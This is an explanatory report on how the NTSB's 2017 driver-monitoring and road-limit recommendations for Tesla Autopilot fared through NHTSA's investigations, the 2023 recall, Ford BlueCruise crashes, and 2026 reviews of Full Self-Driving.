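Tesla can also point to its explicit warnings. In the manual for the Culver City car, it told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. It also described the situation in which the crash occurred, warning that the cruise control may not brake for a stationary vehicle when the one ahead moves out of the way. But the driver told the NTSB that he had never read the manual. He had learned to use Autopilot from a salesman and already knew that the car did not fully drive itself, so telling him this more clearly would probably not have helped.

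Tesla monitored drivers in addition to printing warnings. In the Culver City car, if the driver did not respond to the first visual alert, a chime sounded after 15 seconds and another 10 seconds later. After 5 more seconds, the car sounded a third chime and began slowing to a stop. Tesla later shortened the wait before the first alert at low speeds.

The NTSB objected to monitoring drivers by measuring force on the steering wheel. Any detectable force cancelled the warnings and restarted the timer, so more frequent alerts mainly made drivers touch the wheel more often. The warnings could also come too late. The NTSB reported that in the Delray Beach crash, the car detected no force on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds before impact and gave no warning. Even the 15-second limit in the United Nations regulation would have been too long to help in that crash.

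Saleem, in *Tesla (TSLA) Trolls Attack the Wikipedia Page of the NTSB Director*, describes an MIT study of 290 occasions on which drivers turned Autopilot off. The drivers looked at the road less before switching to manual driving than after. Saleem presents the study as support for Homendy's criticism of the Full Self-Driving name, but the finding he quotes is better evidence for H-17-42 because it is about where drivers looked, not what the name led them to believe.

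Tesla's best answer to H-17-42 came in 2021, when it began monitoring drivers with a camera inside some cars. This was much closer to what the NTSB had requested than measuring torque, but Homendy still asked for action on both recommendations that October. It was also unclear how many cars had effective camera monitoring. In a February 2022 letter, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey asked Tesla whether every car with Autopilot or FSD had a camera system that restricted use of those features when the camera was covered or the driver looked away (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2022).

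Finally, Tesla argues that its cars crash less. It has published crash rates since 2018, and ArenaEV's *Tesla sends an open letter to US senators* gives the figures Tesla cited for the last quarter of 2021. Tesla counted one crash per 4.31 million miles with its driver assistance on, against a national figure of one per 484,000 miles. Highway driving probably accounts for much of that ninefold gap, as with Tesla's earlier figures. Homendy's case did not depend on the average rate, because better monitoring could still prevent some of the remaining crashes even if Autopilot were safer overall.

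### Whether Tesla or Musk answered

Neither Tesla nor Musk is known to have publicly answered Homendy's letter. Tesla had disbanded its media relations department, and it did not respond when McFarland asked for comment the day after the letter. Its failure to answer a reporter doesn't show that it also failed to answer the NTSB. But the NTSB publishes its correspondence on recommendations, so a formal reply would probably have become public, though a private call or message might not have.

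Musk tweeted Homendy's Wikipedia page after she criticised the Full Self-Driving name, but he did not respond to the contents of her letter. Saleem reports that Wikipedia locked the page after several attacks on it. Homendy told McFarland that other carmakers did not respond to the NTSB in this way, and that recipients typically adopt more than 80% of its recommendations.

Tesla came closest to replying on March 4, 2022, when Rohan Patel, its senior director of public policy, answered Senators Blumenthal and Markey. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Tells U.S. Lawmakers Autopilot Requires 'Constant Monitoring'* (2022) reports that he defended Autopilot and FSD as helping customers drive more safely than the average US driver, but acknowledged that both require "the constant monitoring and attention of the driver". The NTSB's complaint, however, was that Tesla's cars did too little to secure that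 attention.

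## NHTSA's recall and where the recommendations stand, 2020–2026

After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB also took its concerns about Autopilot to NHTSA, which could order a recall. In recommendation H-20-2, issued in 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limitations, foreseeable misuse by drivers, and the ability to use it outside its intended conditions posed an unreasonable risk to safety. It also asked NHTSA to make Tesla correct any defect the evaluation found.

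In June, NHTSA (2020) replied that it had "not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot is warranted". It argued that a Level 2 system assists a driver who must stay attentive, and that many other models offered similar technology. It asked the NTSB to classify H-20-2 as "Closed—Reconsidered", which would have meant the NTSB accepted the refusal.

NHTSA made the same request about H-17-38, the 2017 recommendation to find a way to verify that carmakers limit where their systems work. It gave more detailed reasons this time. The conditions a system is designed for can include speed, road type, weather, light and traffic. Systems differ between carmakers and change with software updates, while a federal standard has to be objective and practicable. If a system works only on mapped roads, testers can't safely test its other limits on a closed track.

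These are good reasons to doubt that one test could cover every condition. They are less convincing as objections to a check on road type alone, which was the issue in the two Florida crashes. They also have little bearing on H-20-2, because a defect investigation does not depend on a standard.

### From eleven crashes to a recall

Fourteen months later, NHTSA opened the investigation it had considered unwarranted, PE21-020. NHTSA's opening document, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), lists eleven crashes since January 2018, including the one in Culver City. In each, a Tesla using Autopilot or its cruise control hit a vehicle at a scene first responders were attending. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked by emergency lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. NHTSA planned to examine how Tesla kept drivers engaged and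 where Autopilot would operate, so the inquiry covered much of what the NTSB had requested in H-20-2.

In June 2022, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. By then it had identified 16 such crashes, all on controlled-access highways. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), drivers in the crashes with video could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact, although every car had registered hands on the wheel. Nine of the eleven cars gave no engagement alert until the last minute before impact, and four of those gave none at all during the final stretch of Autopilot use.

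This is stronger evidence for H-17-42 than the NTSB had from Williston, where the driver's hands were mostly off the wheel. Here, most drivers seem to have done what the car's monitoring required but still did not react.

NHTSA also examined 106 Tesla crashes of various kinds. In about half, the driver had not responded adequately. In about a quarter, the main factor appeared to be the use of Autopilot in conditions the manual warned about, such as roads without limited access, or rain, snow and ice. This supports the concern behind H-17-41, though limiting Autopilot by road type would not prevent its use in bad weather. NHTSA applied the position on foreseeable misuse from its 2016 bulletin to Autopilot.

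NHTSA closed the investigation on April 25, 2024. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing summary, the agency counts 956 crashes reported by the end of August 2023. It set aside 489 of them, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, or the crash was unrelated. The other 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
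- In 145, the car left the road in low-traction conditions, such as on wet pavement.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently turned off Autosteer by moving the wheel.

Thirteen of the 467 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. A companion document, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), places all 13 in the first group. It also lists 75 FSD Beta crashes, one of them fatal, that are not among the 467. The investigation therefore provides much more evidence about Autopilot than about FSD.

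NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. The hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 with ten seconds or more. In 2017, when the agency closed its Williston inquiry without finding a defect, it had called distractions of more than seven seconds uncommon.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other carmakers' systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with loose limits on Autopilot's use. If a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The other systems NHTSA tested accepted the adjustment and resumed on their own.

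One of the fatal crashes closely resembled those in Williston and Delray Beach. In July 2023, a Model Y traveling at highway speed near Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

None of this shows that Autopilot crashes more often than human drivers or competing systems. Tesla's cars mostly transmit crash data only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and NHTSA found that airbags deployed in 18% of crashes reported to police. Most other carmakers learn of crashes mainly from customers, so they probably miss even more than Tesla does. The NTSB counted 2,439 reports of Level 2 crashes from Tesla from July 2021 through December 2025, about 85% of the total, and thought differences in reporting partly explained that share. NHTSA based its defect finding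 on how the crashes happened as well as how many there were, which seems sensible given these gaps in the data.

### What the recall changed

Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on December 12, 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. It covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly all the Teslas on US roads. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) acknowledged that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". However, Tesla did not concur with NHTSA's analysis and described the recall as voluntary and intended to resolve the investigation.

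Tesla also stated that Autosteer was "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways", except when used with the city-streets feature. This statement is clearer than the manual that NTSB member Christopher Hart had criticized after the Williston crash. It also sets a definite limit for Tesla to enforce under H-17-41, but Tesla did not use the recall to do so.

The remedy was a software update that Tesla sent wirelessly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, or about 99%, had it by the end of 2025. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, divides the remedy into five items, which the table compares with the NTSB's recommendations.

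| Problem | Tesla's change | Effect on the 2017 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers may not realize Autosteer is off | An optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk and turns off steering and cruise control together | Outside both requests, though it may reduce confusion |
| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention requirements near traffic controls | Does not meet H-17-41, because Autopilot remains available |
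| Drivers disengage right after turning it on | More monitoring in the first moments of use | Partly meets H-17-42 |
| Drivers disengage later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutoffs, depending on whether a cabin camera is available | Adds a penalty to H-17-42's alerts, but depends on detecting inattention |
| Alerts are hard to notice | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y | Partly meets the part of H-17-42 about alerts |

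The second item is the most relevant to H-17-41. Tesla chose to monitor the driver more strictly on some parts of unsuitable roads instead of keeping Autopilot off them. This might help at a traffic light, but in the Williston and Delray Beach crashes the Tesla had the right of way, so there may have been no traffic control ahead to trigger the stricter monitoring.

For H-17-42, the recall improved warnings and penalties more than it improved how the car senses the driver's attention. NHTSA's test center covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when warnings began between cars with and without the remedy. A driver who blocks the camera might therefore notice little improvement.

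NHTSA still had doubts about the recall update, so it opened a new inquiry, RQ24-009, on the day it closed the old one. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports 20 crashes of cars that already had the update, none with a recorded injury. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved low traction and five followed an inadvertent override. The update therefore did not eliminate any of these three types of crash, but judging whether it made them less common would require the number of miles driven.

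NHTSA also objected that owners had to turn on the single-pull setting themselves and could turn it off, even while driving. After the recall, Tesla changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that follows activation. It also released separate updates to reduce hydroplaning crashes and high-speed crashes in turn lanes, and NHTSA wanted to know why these were not part of the recall. As of early December 2026, NHTSA is not known to have closed or upgraded RQ24-009.

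### Two crashes with better safeguards

The NTSB did not send its 2017 recommendations to Ford because Ford did not yet make Level 2 cars. By 2024, Ford's BlueCruise system had much of what the NTSB had wanted from Tesla. Drivers could use its hands-free mode only on mapped highways with ramps, and a camera on the steering column tracked their gaze. In two crashes early that year, Mustang Mach-E cars in this mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people.

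On February 24, 2024, a driver in San Antonio was following directions to a charging station when his car hit a Honda stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10, killing the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at his car's central screen for four seconds and at the road for one, split across three glances. The system classified him as attentive until the impact because its distraction alert required five uninterrupted seconds of looking away, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the timer.

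The San Antonio driver's distraction was easier to see over a longer period. The NTSB calculated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds and received two alerts in that time. Euro NCAP, a European car safety rating program, sets a stricter standard for its top rating. A car must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded that limit.

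The Philadelphia crash on March 3, which killed two people, is weaker evidence about driver monitoring because the driver was impaired by alcohol and going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. A camera image taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. When the NTSB had another person recreate her position and look at a phone held there, the monitoring system consistently recorded him as looking through the windshield.

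Both crashes happened on the kind of highway BlueCruise was meant for, so, as in the two California crashes, a limit on road type would not have helped. The NTSB still praised Ford's restriction. For H-17-42, the crashes show that how well a driver-monitoring camera works also depends on how long the car waits before it gives an alert and what it counts as looking at the road.

The NTSB addressed these details in its new recommendations. The NTSB's letter to NHTSA in April 2026 contains three:

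- H-26-2 would require new Level 2 cars to notify their maker of crashes that it must report to NHTSA.
- H-26-3 would require them to record data about the automation, including driver alerts and system faults.
- H-26-4 would require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away, distinguishes the road from a phone held in front of it, and times its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away.

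H-26-4 could matter most for the dispute with Tesla. If NHTSA adopted it as a rule, Tesla would have to comply even if it never answered the NTSB. H-26-3 may face more resistance, since in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider similar changes to its data-recorder rule. The NTSB also asked the Transportation Department, in H-26-1, to issue guidelines for partial automation, and it asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring and safeguards against speeding.

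The new recommendations replaced several older ones to NHTSA. The NTSB closed H-17-39 and H-17-40, on recording and reporting automation data, as unacceptable and superseded. It closed H-20-3 and H-20-4, on standards for driver monitoring, as acceptable and superseded. It gave the acceptable rating because NHTSA was continuing its research, though the agency had not yet issued any standard.

### The status of the 2017 recommendations

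H-17-42 is still open. The NTSB's 2026 report lists it as "Open—Acceptable Response" for five carmakers and "Open—Unacceptable Response" for one. The report does not name the sixth carmaker, but it is evidently Tesla, the only one with that rating in February 2021.

H-17-41 also appears to be open. The NTSB's overview of its automation cases lists it and marks only a related recommendation, H-17-43, as closed. Neither the overview nor the 2026 report gives the status of H-17-41 by carmaker, but there is no clear sign that Tesla's unacceptable rating has changed since 2021. The NTSB had little reason to change the rating after the recall, since drivers could still use Autopilot off the highway.

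The NTSB now rates NHTSA's response to H-20-2 as acceptable, though that recommendation is open too. NHTSA eventually conducted the evaluation it had declined to begin in 2020 and obtained a recall. Leaving the recommendation open seems reasonable while NHTSA is still assessing whether the remedy works.

### Full Self-Driving in 2026

NHTSA has also investigated FSD. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes two investigations. NHTSA opened one of them in October 2025, covering 2.9 million cars, over more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. It is mainly about how well FSD drives, which neither 2017 recommendation addressed.

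The other investigation examines how FSD performs in poor visibility and covers 3.2 million cars. NHTSA (2026) upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, in March. The agency had found crashes in which FSD did not detect that its view had deteriorated, or did not alert the driver with enough time to react. In each crash, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This is close to the concern behind H-17-41, because a system can't stay within its intended conditions if it doesn't detect when it has left them.

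NHTSA opened two more reviews of Tesla in the fall, but they concern driverless cars, which have no driver to monitor. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) covers how Tesla certified a car without a steering wheel or pedals, and *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers a petition about speeding by Tesla's robotaxis.

In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois wrote to the transportation secretary about drivers who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas. He cited 43 videos that NBC News had identified, 17 of them from 2026. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated how well Tesla's safeguards work when something blocks the cabin camera, or when drivers wear sunglasses or hats to interfere with it. The videos aren't evidence of how common this is, and some may be staged. But a sleeping driver should be relatively easy for a monitoring system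 to detect, so even a few genuine examples would be a serious concern.

On June 19 of that year, a Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The crash at first seemed to be another case of a driver relying too much on the automation. The driver told police he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. But Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of artificial intelligence, wrote that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

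The car's data support Elluswamy on that point. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary report released on July 15, states that the driver had engaged FSD but overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The Associated Press (2026) took this to suggest that the software was not to blame. That seems likely for the speed, but the preliminary findings do not explain why the driver pressed the pedal or whether he was conscious. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

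NHTSA is also investigating the Katy crash. Reuters' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* reports that since 2016 the agency has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes in which it suspected driver assistance was in use, and that these crashes involved about two dozen deaths. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026), published in November, describes further cases from partly redacted federal records. A record that the system was engaged does not establish that it caused a crash. At Katy, investigators needed the pedal data to learn that the driver had overridden the system.
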